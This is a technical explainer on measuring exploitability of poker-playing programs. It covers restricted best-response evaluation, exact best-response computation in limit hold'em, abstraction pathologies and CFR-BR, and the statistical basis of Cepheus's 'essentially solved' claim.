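# Exploitability Against Restricted Opponents in Large Imperfect-Information Games

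## Exploitability and what changes when the opponent is restricted

The exploitability of a strategy is how far its average result against the opponent best equipped to beat it falls short of what a perfect player could guarantee. A strategy with zero exploitability achieves that guarantee even against an opponent who knows the whole strategy. Poker researchers adopted the measure because, unlike match results between programs, it does not depend on which opponents happen to enter. Nobody can compute this worst case in the larger forms of poker, so most published figures come from weaker opponents that researchers are able to build. The meaning of such a figure depends on how the opponent was weaker.

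### Heads-up Texas hold'em

"Heads-up" means that two people play. Before the deal, the player in the dealer position puts a forced bet, the small blind, into the pot, and the other player puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two private cards. There are four rounds of betting: one after the private cards, one after three public cards are dealt face up, and one after each of two more public cards. A player who faces a bet may fold (give up the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (match it and add more). A player who faces no bet may check (decline to bet). If nobody folds, both players show their cards, and the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public ones. The players then swap positions for the next hand.

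In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, so a player never has more than three choices. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to an entire stack (going all-in). The Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest for poker programs, gives each side 200 big blinds and refills the stacks after every hand, so each hand is a new sample of the same game. The choice of bet sizes makes no-limit far larger than limit. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), which describes a no-limit program of the same name, puts limit hold'em at just under 10^14 decision points and no-limit at more than 10^160.

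### Strategies and the value of a game

An information set is a group of game states that the player to act cannot tell apart. A poker player who is dealt two aces faces 1,225 possible states, one for every pair of cards the opponent could hold, and has to act the same way in all of them. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) defines a strategy as assigning a probability to every available action at each information set. The probabilities matter because predictable play reveals information. If you bet only with strong hands, your opponent learns to fold when you bet.

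Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, so one player wins exactly what the other loses. We write u(σ, τ) for the average payoff to a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ, averaged over the cards and both players' random choices. A best response to σ is a strategy τ that minimizes u(σ, τ), and so wins the most against σ. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

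John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a two-player zero-sum game, the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can limit that player. This payoff is the game value, v∗. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that the equilibrium strategies in these games are exactly those that guarantee v∗ against any opponent, which makes equilibrium worth pursuing in poker. This equivalence fails in games that have three or more players or are not zero-sum, where an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little.

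### Measuring the shortfall

Exploitability is the gap between the game value and what a strategy earns against its best response:

ε(σ) = v∗ − u(σ, b(σ)), where b(σ) is a best response to σ.

It cannot be negative, since no strategy guarantees more than v∗, and it is zero exactly when σ is an equilibrium strategy.

In poker, the two positions are not equally good, and in a large game nobody knows v∗ for either of them. Johanson and colleagues avoid needing v∗ by having the players alternate positions. One position's value is the negative of the other's, so the two values cancel over a pair of hands, and exploitability is the average of the best response's winnings from the two positions. An evaluator can therefore compute exploitability without first solving the game, provided that computing the best response is feasible.

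Researchers report the result in mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game), where a "game" is a single hand. Some write the same unit as mBB/h. Moravčík and colleagues note that professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizable margin.

As a reference point, a player who always folds loses the big blind (1,000 mbb) in one position and the small blind (500 mbb) in the other. With alternating positions, this averages 750 mbb/g, fifteen times the professional's margin. The figure is the same in limit and no-limit because the opponent can win only the blinds. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) lists the same strategy at 1.50 big blinds because its table uses NashConv, which adds the losses in the two positions instead of averaging them.

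Even when computed exactly, exploitability measures only how much the worst-case opponent wins, not how hard that opponent is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play therefore has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

### A smaller class of opponents

Suppose now that the evaluator can only try opponents from some class C. Restricted exploitability is the same shortfall with the search confined to that class:

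ε_C(σ) = v∗ − (the smallest value of u(σ, τ) for any τ in C).

Enlarging C removes no opponents, so ε_C(σ) either rises or stays the same. When C contains every possible strategy, ε_C(σ) equals ε(σ). Restricted exploitability is therefore a lower bound on full exploitability for any C. The bound may be very loose, and it may even be negative, which full exploitability never is.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show all of this. Let the winner take one point from the loser, so that the game value is zero and the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time. Consider a player who leans slightly towards rock, with 0.4 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.3 scissors. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock 0.4 of the time and loses to scissors 0.3 of the time, for an average win of 0.1 per game. Rock wins 0.3 and loses 0.3, which comes to nothing. Scissors wins 0.3 and loses 0.4, for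 an average loss of 0.1. More generally, an opponent who plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability s wins 0.1 × (p − s). The strategy's exploitability is 0.1, but an evaluator reports that figure only if the rules of the evaluation permit enough paper:

| What the evaluator may play | Restricted exploitability |
|---|---|
| Scissors only | −0.1 |
| Rock only | 0 |
| Rock and scissors in any mix | 0 |
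| Anything, but paper in at most one game in five | 0.02 |
| Anything | 0.1 |

Every row tests the same strategy. An evaluator limited to rock finds no weakness, and one limited to scissors produces a negative bound, which a careless reader might mistake for unusual strength.

A negative value can arise only when every opponent in C does worse than the game value against σ. This cannot happen if C contains an equilibrium strategy for the opponent, because such a strategy never does worse than the game value against anyone. It also cannot happen if C contains a copy of σ and positions alternate, because a strategy breaks even against itself. A negative value therefore partly reflects the evaluator's weakness, since the evaluator would have done better by copying σ.

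Including an equilibrium strategy in the class C does little by itself to reveal exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mix breaks even on average against every strategy, including one that always plays rock and would lose a point per game to paper. Moravčík and colleagues use nearly this example to explain why head-to-head matches are a bad guide to exploitability. A tournament is in effect a restricted measurement in which C is the list of entrants, and that list may not include the right counter-strategy.

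The same thing happens in poker, at a much larger scale. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, consider a player who always calls. The best response is to wait until all the public cards are out and then go all-in whenever the chance of winning exceeds one half. That happens on half of all hands, and the all-in bet wins 75% of the time. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the average gain is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200, or 50 big blinds per hand (50,000 mbb/g). If the evaluator is not allowed to bet, both players call to the end, the outcome depends only on the cards dealt, and the evaluator's average win is zero.

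A player that always folds is a less extreme case. Moravčík and colleagues report that an exploiter allowed only to fold and call wins 250 mbb/g from this player, a third of its true exploitability of 750 mbb/g. The gap arises because the player checks when it faces no bet. In the small blind, it folds at once and loses 500 mbb/g. In the big blind, the exploiter only calls, so the player checks to the end of the hand and breaks even on average. Its average loss across the two positions is therefore 250 mbb/g.

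These figures are lower bounds because, as Lisý and Bowling explain, an exploiter that plays by the rules is itself a legal strategy, and no legal strategy can win more on average than the best response. There is no need to describe the class C in advance, since a single program can serve as a class with one member, and its true average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for studying games by simulation, defines a restricted game as one in which every player must choose from a limited set of strategies, such as an auction whose bidders all follow one simple rule. Restricted exploitability limits only the opponent and takes the strategy under test as given. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of methods for analysing a large game through restricted ones, includes a remark closer to the poker case. It notes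 that researchers who have only approximate best responses obtain a lower bound on regret (what a player could gain by switching strategy), and that better responses improve the estimate.

### Strategies, computation and games watched

"Restricted" covers at least three different things in this literature, and they do not fail in the same way.

An evaluator can restrict the opponent to certain bet sizes or certain moves, as with the rock-only player and the poker player who is not allowed to bet. Such a class of strategies is easy to define, and the evaluator could in principle find its best member exactly, but the class may exclude the winning move.

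A computational restriction leaves the opponent every legal move but limits the work it can do to choose among them. Local best response, for example, is an exploiter that looks one action ahead and assumes no further betting. Logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner might assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, limits its adversaries to polynomial time, so their running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input size. How much such a limit weakens the opponent depends on the strategy under attack. The best response to a player who always folds is to raise every hand, which can be worked out without a computer, but an exact calculation against a no-limit program with few obvious faults would have to cover a game of 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the amount of training an exploiter needs could therefore indicate how strong a strategy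 is.

Limiting the number of games an observer may watch is a different kind of restriction, because it need not weaken the opponent. The opponent may play a best response and win as much as possible, while luck hides this from anyone who sees only the results. When DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 492 mbb/g over 44,852 hands, nearly ten times the margin that professionals call sizable, the 95% confidence interval was still ±220. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so narrowing it to ±50 would take about 870,000 hands. Moravčík and colleagues reached ±40 on the same hands with a technique that removes much of the luck but requires the program's action probabilities. The 2015 claim that the program Cepheus had "essentially solved" limit hold'em relied on a limit on the number of games.

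Having few games is also a disadvantage for an opponent who must learn the strategy by playing against it. Computing a best response requires complete knowledge of the strategy it exploits. The least exploitable limit program that Johanson and colleagues had found lost 135 mbb/g to its best response, and they thought an adversary without that knowledge was unlikely to win as much.

Evaluations usually combine these restrictions, which can make it hard to tell which one produced a given result. Lisý and Bowling tested a no-limit program called "Full Cards", which distinguishes every hand but plans with only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet, and all-in. It treats any other bet as one of those four. An exact best response limited to the same four actions wins 90 mbb/g against it, while local best response with those actions loses 536 ± 87 mbb/g. Sampling error is far too small to explain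 the gap of 626 mbb/g, which arises because local best response looks only one action ahead. When Lisý and Bowling gave local best response 56 betting options, it won 2,403 mbb/g, more than three times what a player loses by folding every hand.

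## Computing the exact best response in limit hold'em

Limit hold'em is small enough that an evaluator can compute the exact best response without restricting the opponent. Before 2011, nobody had done this for a serious program in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, because the obvious method would have taken years. Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day.

### The textbook calculation

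A best response is much easier to find than an equilibrium because the opponent's strategy is fixed. The best response can be computed in one pass through the game, working backwards from the end.

Suppose a hand has reached its end and the responder holds two kings. The responder cannot see the opponent's cards but knows the opponent's strategy, so it can work out how likely each possible hand was to produce the betting so far. These probabilities, one for each private hand, are the opponent's range. Weighting the result against each hand by its probability gives the value of reaching this point with two kings. At earlier points, the responder takes the action with the highest value when it has a choice, and adds up the values of the branches when the opponent or the deck decides. The total at the start of the game is the amount the best response wins.

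This method visits every game state once. Johanson and colleagues put the number of states at 9.17 × 10^17, and visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson (2013) later counted 3.16 × 10^17 states in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, which would still take more than three years to visit at the same speed.

### Four shortcuts

The largest saving comes from looking up the opponent's strategy once for all of the responder's possible hands, where the textbook method repeats the lookups for each hand. The lookups can be shared because the opponent cannot see the responder's cards, so its play does not depend on them. Johanson and colleagues organize the calculation around public states. A public state groups all the situations that look the same to an onlooker who sees the bets and the public cards but no private cards, and within it each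 player may hold up to 1,326 different hands. They walk the tree of public states once, carrying the opponent's whole range down the tree and bringing back a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. Where the responder has to act, they pick the best action separately for each hand. Lookups are slow because a strategy can fill many gigabytes of disk, and Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

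Sorting the hands from weakest to strongest also speeds up the calculation at showdowns. Once all five public cards are out, each player has 1,081 possible hands, and comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million comparisons. But to value a hand, the responder needs only the total probability that the opponent holds a weaker, equal or stronger hand. Moving up to the next hand shifts the boundaries between these groups slightly, so a single pass along the sorted list values every hand. Because the two players cannot hold the same card, the calculation subtracts the opponent's hands that contain the responder's first card, then those that contain the second, and adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. The result is the same as before, but the calculation is 7.7 times faster.

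No suit outranks another in poker, so many deals differ only in the names of the suits. There are 22,100 possible flops (the first three public cards), but only 1,755 that differ by more than a relabeling of suits. The calculation handles one flop of each kind and weights it by the number of flops it represents, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy under test also treats equivalent suits alike.

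Finally, the work can be divided between machines. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, giving 12,285 separate subgames for each position and 24,570 in all. Each takes about four and a half minutes, so one processor would need 76 days for all of them. With 72 processors the job takes just over a day, and combining the results takes less than a minute. The ten-year estimate assumed a machine that processes three billion states a second, so the saving is much greater than the ratio of ten years to 76 days.

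These shortcuts involve no approximation, so the results are exact apart from rounding. As a check, the figure for a player who always raises, 3,698 mbb/g, matched one a poker forum user had calculated in 2007. A player who always calls loses 1,163 mbb/g in limit, compared with 50,000 in no-limit.

The method needs a program's complete strategy, so Johanson and colleagues could test competition programs only because the developers cooperated. The strategy must also stay the same during play.

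### What the competition had missed

The table gives their results for seven programs from the 2010 competition, next to each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | 0 |
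| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper beat both versions of Hyperborean, though the second by less than the margin of error, and it was more than twice as exploitable as either. PULPO won the bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all entrants, despite being more than half as exploitable as a player who folds every hand. PULPO's author had not tried to approximate an equilibrium. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports further matches, in which PULPO lost to the less exploitable Hyperborean by only 2 ± 4 mbb/g, a result indistinguishable from a tie. Yet a best response would win almost three times as much from PULPO as from that Hyperborean.

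Low exploitability and good results can go together. Johanson repeated the measurements in 2012, when the program Slumbot won both events and was the least exploitable of the four he tested, at 91 mbb/g. The other three were exploitable for 106 to 324 mbb/g and lost to Slumbot by 4 to 21 mbb/g.

Weakness alone does not seem to explain why the entrants failed to punish each other's mistakes. In 2017 the University of Alberta group reported results for its older programs against Cepheus, which it had also built and whose exploitability is below 1 mbb/g. All but one program played two million hands, with each deal played twice from opposite seats to reduce luck. Every program except PsOpti4, the group's 2006 entry, lost by less than 31 mbb/g. One of them, Polaris 2008, drew on five strategies that Johanson and colleagues had found exploitable for between 227 and 264 mbb/g.

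The losses are small because Cepheus profits only from errors that lose chips against equilibrium play. Like the equilibrium mix in rock-paper-scissors, it does not target an opponent's weaknesses.

Most of the older programs improved on their predecessors by both measures, but Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than earlier versions had and was more exploitable. Its designers had used "strategy grafting", which solves the game in fragments and joins the solutions. This let the program distinguish hands more finely than memory would otherwise have allowed, but gave no guarantee about its exploitability. Match results alone, even against a nearly perfect opponent, would have made it look like a clear improvement.

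### When a better solution is more exploitable

Programmers in these years could not solve limit hold'em directly, so they solved a smaller game instead. Card abstraction shrinks the game by treating similar hands as one hand. A programmer might sort the possible hands on each round into ten groups by strength, solve the resulting abstract game, and use the solution in real play. Most teams assumed that a finer abstraction would give a less exploitable strategy.

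Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a toy game with a six-card deck (two kings, two queens and two jacks) in which each player gets one private card and a single public card follows. They measured exploitability in thousandths of the first-round bet per hand. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen in the private hand, the solution was exploitable for 272. When both could tell all three ranks apart, it was exploitable for 360. Because a game can have several equilibria, they also searched for the least exploitable one in the finer game, which was still exploitable for 358. In a no-limit version, exploitability also rose, from 238 to 373, when both players were allowed to make a pot-sized bet as well as go all-in.

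Waugh and colleagues explain the problem using a game small enough to solve by hand. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the table shows what the row player wins.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player's best strategy is to choose B eight times in nine, which guarantees an average of 5⅓. If an abstraction leaves only B for the row player and only c for the column player, the solution is to play B, which wins at least 5 in the full game. If A is then added to the abstraction, the solution switches to A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins only 5. But A wins nothing if a real opponent plays d. Adding A makes the solution worse in the full game because the solver uses A to exploit an opponent who cannot play d.

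Giving the *opponent* more options can also do harm. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that plays B with probability at least 5/8 is a solution, and the true equilibrium is among them. The worst of these solutions guarantees 3.75 in the full game. If c is added, the only solution plays B with probability 6/11, which guarantees about 3.27 in the full game. The row player's payoff against c falls as it plays B more often, so the solver reduces B. Because d is missing, the solver does not account for the loss against d, which is larger than the gain against c.

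Larger abstractions raise exploitability less often in real poker than the toy game suggested, at least when the abstraction is of cards. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, and with each of them exploitability fell as the abstraction grew. The Alberta programs they charted between 2007 and 2010 also improved steadily, though the chart has no entry for 2009.

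They did find a related problem within a single abstraction. Most competitors solved their abstract games with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which two strategies play each other repeatedly. At every information set, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy, and it shifts probability towards the actions with the highest totals. The average strategy approaches an equilibrium of the abstract game. Its exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose, even as it kept getting closer to the abstract equilibrium. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports one such run, which reached 277 mbb/g after about 45 minutes on 48 processor cores and then drifted up to 305.

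The 2011 paper calls this overfitting, by analogy with a model that keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. It leaves the cause open, but the small matrix game suggests that the later stages of training may be perfecting the strategy against an opponent who cannot exploit it properly. This explanation fits another finding from 2011, that paying the winner of each hand a 7% bonus during training slightly lowered real exploitability, from 267 to 261 mbb/g, even though the bonus makes the abstract game less like poker.

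### Training against a real opponent

Waugh and colleagues had proved that one arrangement is safe. If the abstraction restricts only the player and leaves the opponent the full game, refining it never makes the solution more exploitable. The solver is then looking for

max over σ in S of (min over all τ of u(σ, τ)),

where S is the set of strategies that the abstraction can express and τ is any real opponent. A finer abstraction enlarges S, and a maximum cannot fall when there is more to choose from. The obstacle was memory. Running CFR for an unrestricted opponent in limit hold'em would have taken 140 terabytes, mainly to store the opponent's running totals.

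Johanson and colleagues avoided this in 2012 with a method called CFR-BR, in which the opponent plays a best response to the current strategy at every step of training. Because this opponent always does as well as it could have, it needs no running totals, and the proof that CFR converges still holds. Computing a complete best response would have taken 76 processor-days per step, so they dealt a random flop and fourth public card at each step and computed the best response only for the rest of the game. In the earlier rounds, the opponent learned by ordinary CFR. The opponent then needed about one gigabyte of memory.

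The improvement was large. Both methods used the same abstractions in each row below, so the strategies are equally coarse.

| Abstraction | Exploitability with CFR (mbb/g) | Exploitability with CFR-BR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 groups of hands per round | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups per round, earlier groups forgotten | 289 | 61 |
| The one used by Hyperborean in 2011 | 104 | 41 |

At least 60% of Hyperborean's exploitability thus came from the choice of strategy within the abstraction, not from the abstraction's coarseness. Even a strategy with two groups per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, was exploitable for 218 mbb/g, less than most of the 2010 programs in the first table.

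In matches, however, CFR-BR strategies do worse than CFR strategies from the same abstraction. They lost to the CFR strategies by 17 to 26 mbb/g, and they lost to the much larger Hyperborean by more than the CFR strategies did. These results would be expected if ordinary CFR learns to exploit the abstraction's blind spots, because other competition programs also use abstractions and probably share some of those blind spots.

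Johanson reports that more training lowered the best strategy's exploitability to 37 mbb/g, and that a much larger abstraction, which grouped hands only on the final round and needed about two terabytes of memory, produced a strategy at 26.6 mbb/g. The group had hoped to reach 1 mbb/g this way but concluded that it could not. Cepheus later got below 1 mbb/g by using no abstraction.

### Why the method stops at no-limit

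Johanson counted both games as the Annual Computer Poker Competition plays them, with no-limit stacks of 20,000 chips and a big blind of 100.

| | Limit | No-limit |
|---|---|---|
| Betting sequences that lead to a decision | 6,378 | 1.1 × 10^151 |
| Decision points (information sets) | 3.2 × 10^14 | 6.4 × 10^161 |
| Decision points after merging equivalent suits | 1.4 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^160 |

The whole difference between limit and no-limit comes from the betting, which the 2011 shortcuts do not reduce. Carrying whole ranges, sorting hands and merging suits all save work on cards, but the calculation must still visit every betting sequence. No-limit has about 10^147 times as many sequences as limit, too many to handle by adding processors.

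Much of this size comes from how finely the stacks are divided into chips. The 2009 competition also used stacks of 200 big blinds, but with a big blind of 2 chips and stacks of 400, and the game had 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. In 2010 the competitors chose to multiply the blinds and stacks by 50, which gave players many more bet sizes to choose from. Johanson doubts that a program gains much from distinguishing a bet of 99 chips from one of 101 when the stack is 20,000. An exact best response must still consider both bets, because a program may respond badly to one of them. Returning to the 2009 blinds and stacks would not make the computation feasible, since 10^48 decision points are also far too many.

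Johanson proposed a miniature no-limit game for measuring how much a program loses by planning with only a few bet sizes. The game has a 20-card deck, two betting rounds and stacks of ten big blinds, so it has only about 3.1 billion decision points. That is small enough to compute an exact best response, but he left open whether the game is complex enough that very simple strategies, such as always either folding or going all-in, would do poorly.

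## The statistical standard behind "essentially solved"

In January 2015, three members of the University of Alberta group and an independent programmer, Oskari Tammelin, announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, compared with 37 mbb/g for the strategy the group had computed with CFR-BR in 2012. An exact solution would have an exploitability of zero, so "essentially solved" requires a standard for how small the remaining flaw must be. Their standard was that a human lifetime of poker should be too short to reveal it.

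### The computation

Without an abstraction, the calculation had to cover all 1.38 × 10^13 decision points that remain after merging equivalent suits. Cepheus's designers used CFR+, a variant of CFR that Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, had introduced the year before. In ordinary CFR, the running total for an action can sink far below zero. If an action does worse by one chip for a thousand rounds and then starts doing better by one chip, CFR needs about another thousand rounds before it plays that action again. CFR+ replaces negative totals with zero after every round:

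new total = max(old total + latest gain, 0).

CFR+ therefore plays the action again as soon as it proves useful. It also works through the whole game on every iteration, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it. The many zeros make the totals easier to compress. The uncompressed data would have filled 262 terabytes, but the final run needed 10.9 terabytes.

The run completed 1,579 rounds in 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, or about 900 core-years. Part of that time went into averaging the strategies from different rounds, as ordinary CFR requires, but the team discarded the average because it was more exploitable than the current strategy. Cepheus therefore plays the strategy that CFR+ had reached when the run ended. Tammelin had seen in experiments that this strategy tends to approach an equilibrium. Later in 2015, *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin,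 Burch and colleagues) proved that CFR+ is sound. The figure of 0.986 does not depend on the experiments or the proof, because the team measured the finished strategy with the exact best response calculation from 2011.

The same calculation puts the game value for the dealer between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. Cepheus wins at least the lower amount on average as dealer, whoever the opponent is, and no opponent can win more than the higher amount on average when Cepheus is not the dealer. Exploitability is averaged over the two positions, so it is half the gap between these bounds, or about 1.0 mbb/g from these rounded figures.

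### Grades of "solved"

Bowling and colleagues start from three grades of solution that Victor Allis defined in 1994. A game is ultra-weakly solved if someone has determined its value from the starting position, even if nobody knows how to achieve that value in play. It is weakly solved if someone also knows a strategy that achieves at least that value for each player from the starting position, using reasonable computing resources. It is strongly solved if someone knows such a strategy for every legal position, including those that good players would never reach.

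The strong grade does not apply to poker. In chess, the pieces on the board are enough to determine the best move, but the value of a position halfway through a poker hand depends on which private cards each player would have bet this way, so the position has no single value. Neil Burch, one of Cepheus's designers, explained in Card Player's *How Supercomputers Will Transform The Way We Learn Poker* that the correct early play depends on the later play, and the correct later play depends on what happened earlier.

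The term "weakly solved" can also apply to poker, but only with a tolerance for error. Checkers and Connect Four end in a win, a loss or a draw, so a strategy either secures the right result or fails to. The value of poker is an average amount of money, which can be any real number, and CFR+ approaches an equilibrium without necessarily reaching one. Bowling and colleagues therefore call a game "essentially weakly solved" when a computed strategy has an exploitability that cannot be statistically distinguished from zero in a human lifetime of games.

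### A lifetime of hands

To turn this into a number, they imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years:

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.

The opponent plays the best response throughout, so their strategy is unrestricted and only the number of hands is limited.

Luck makes such a limit matter. The result of one hand of limit hold'em has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, a figure for which Bowling and colleagues cite Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008), *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*. The standard deviation of an average over n hands is smaller by a factor of √n. Over millions of hands the average follows a normal distribution, so it falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value about one time in 20. The threshold is the edge that luck of this kind would just cancel:

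1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand, or 1.05 mbb/g.

If the best response wins 1.05 mbb/g on average, it still has a one-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues round this threshold to 1 mbb/g, and Cepheus meets it with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

At this pace, an opponent with an edge of 0.986 mbb/g over Cepheus wins an average of a fifth of a big blind per hour, while the standard deviation of an hour's results is about 70 big blinds. The opponent would need 69 million hands, or 79 years, before the expected winnings reached 1.64 standard deviations. It would take 20 days against the CFR-BR strategy, at 37 mbb/g, and a day and a half against the least exploitable program from the 2010 competition, at 135 mbb/g.

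### How often a lifetime would reveal the flaw

The derivation determines how often a perfect opponent ends up behind, but not directly how often the results would prove that Cepheus has a flaw. Under the usual one-sided test at the 5% level, a strategy is judged flawed when the opponent's total winnings exceed 1.64 standard deviations. A flawless strategy would fail this test one time in 20 through bad luck.

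The table applies the test to an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. Its figures are calculated from the assumptions above, and Bowling and colleagues do not report them.

| Time played | Expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance that the best response is ahead | Chance that the test detects the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 860 | 4,700 | 57% | 7% |
| Ten years | 8,600 | 14,800 | 72% | 14% |
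| One lifetime | 60,500 | 39,200 | 94% | 46% |
| Ten lifetimes | 605,000 | 124,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

After a year, the results are almost useless as evidence. After a lifetime, the best response is very likely to be ahead, and the test detects the flaw in a little under half of all cases because the expected winnings are so close to the threshold. If the expected winnings are exactly 1.64 standard deviations, half of all lifetimes produce more than that. The standard therefore sets the chance of detection at about 50%, although it could be misread as setting it at 5%.

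The arithmetic supports some published descriptions of the result better than others. The Cepheus article correctly states that a strategy at the threshold "has a 1-in-20 chance of winning against its worst-case adversary" after a lifetime of play. For Cepheus itself, the chance is slightly higher, at 6%. Burch said in Card Player that a lifetime is not enough hands for you to be "likely" to tell the difference, which is also correct, but only just, since the chance is 46%.

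In the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015), Michael Bowling said that a perfect opponent could not "be certain" of actually winning. This is true but weak, since no finite number of hands gives certainty about any edge. He made a stronger claim in the South China Morning Post's *Poker playing computer program Cepheus devises ultimate strategy*, saying that after 70 years of perfect play "you still wouldn't be able to say with statistical confidence you were better". In nearly half of lifetimes, however, you would be able to say so. The article's formal definition, that a lifetime of play is "unable" to differentiate the strategy from an exact solution, has the same problem unless "unable" means "more likely than not to fail". The Press Herald reported that Cepheus could stay ahead for at least a human lifetime, but a perfect opponent would be more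 likely to be ahead.

A stricter reading of the definition would need a smaller threshold. For the test to detect exploitability in at most one lifetime in ten, exploitability would have to be below about 0.23 mbb/g, and Cepheus would fail. It would have to reach 2.1 mbb/g for the test to detect it in 95% of lifetimes.

### How the threshold moves

The choice of one lifetime is a convention. If ten people each played the best response for a lifetime and pooled their results, the threshold would fall by a factor of √10, to 0.33 mbb/g, and computers can play that many hands. On the other hand, nobody will play poker 12 hours a day, every day, for 70 years. Someone who played 8 hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would see 16 million hands, for which the threshold is 2.05 mbb/g, well above Cepheus's exploitability.

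The threshold is also proportional to the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation to 2.5 big blinds would lower the threshold to 0.52 mbb/g. Cepheus meets the threshold only if the true standard deviation is at least 4.7 big blinds, just below the "around 5" that Bowling and colleagues assume. The relevant standard deviation is for a best response playing Cepheus, and the best response's style might make results more or less variable than in ordinary matches.

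A noisier game therefore has a looser standard. In an early version of *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand when a no-limit program with stacks of 100 big blinds played itself. The lifetime formula would then allow an exploitability of 2.7 mbb/g, so an opponent could win 2.6 times as much on average as the formula allows in limit.

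The published figure of 0.986 is still impressive, and readers who prefer another threshold can compare the two. More computing would probably have lowered the figure further. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) describes successors to CFR+, one of which outperformed CFR+ in every game tested.

### Removing luck from the results

A harder objection is that someone who watches a lifetime of hands sees much more than the final chip count. If the opponent wins a large pot because the last card completed a flush, an observer can recognize the luck and discount it. Statisticians can do this systematically, which makes the same number of hands more informative.

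The method begins with a value function, a rule that estimates how much a player will win from any given point in a hand. Each time the dealer turns over a card, the evaluator adds a correction to the player's result:

correction = average estimate over all the cards that could have come − estimate for the card that did come.

Suppose a player expects to win 3 big blinds if the next card is a heart and lose 1 if it is not. A heart comes a quarter of the time, so the average is zero. The correction subtracts 3 from the player's result when a heart comes and adds 1 when it does not. These corrections average to zero over many hands (a quarter of −3 plus three quarters of 1), so they leave the expected result unchanged. This remains true even if the estimates of 3 and −1 are wrong. A poor value function removes less of the luck, but it does not favor either player as long as the evaluator chose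 it without looking at the results.

The technique for correcting the luck of the cards is called MIVAT. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) extends it to players' decisions (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018, *AIVAT*). Good poker players act at random some of the time, and a bluff may succeed only because it came up at the right moment. If the evaluator knows a player's strategy, AIVAT can correct for these random choices as it does for the cards. It also replaces the result of the player's actual hand with an average over all the private hands the player might have held, weighted by how likely each was to lead to the same betting. This is valid because the opponent could not see those cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were.

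How much AIVAT helps depends on the value function. In the 2016 experiments, it reduced the standard deviation in no-limit hold'em by 68%, so an evaluator needed about a tenth as many hands. In the toy game Leduc hold'em, where an almost perfect value function was available, the reduction was 99.8% even when the evaluator knew only one player's strategy. Burch and colleagues later achieved an 85% reduction in a no-limit match between a program and human players, which cut the number of hands needed by a factor of 44. AIVAT also narrowed the confidence interval in DeepStack's match against professionals.

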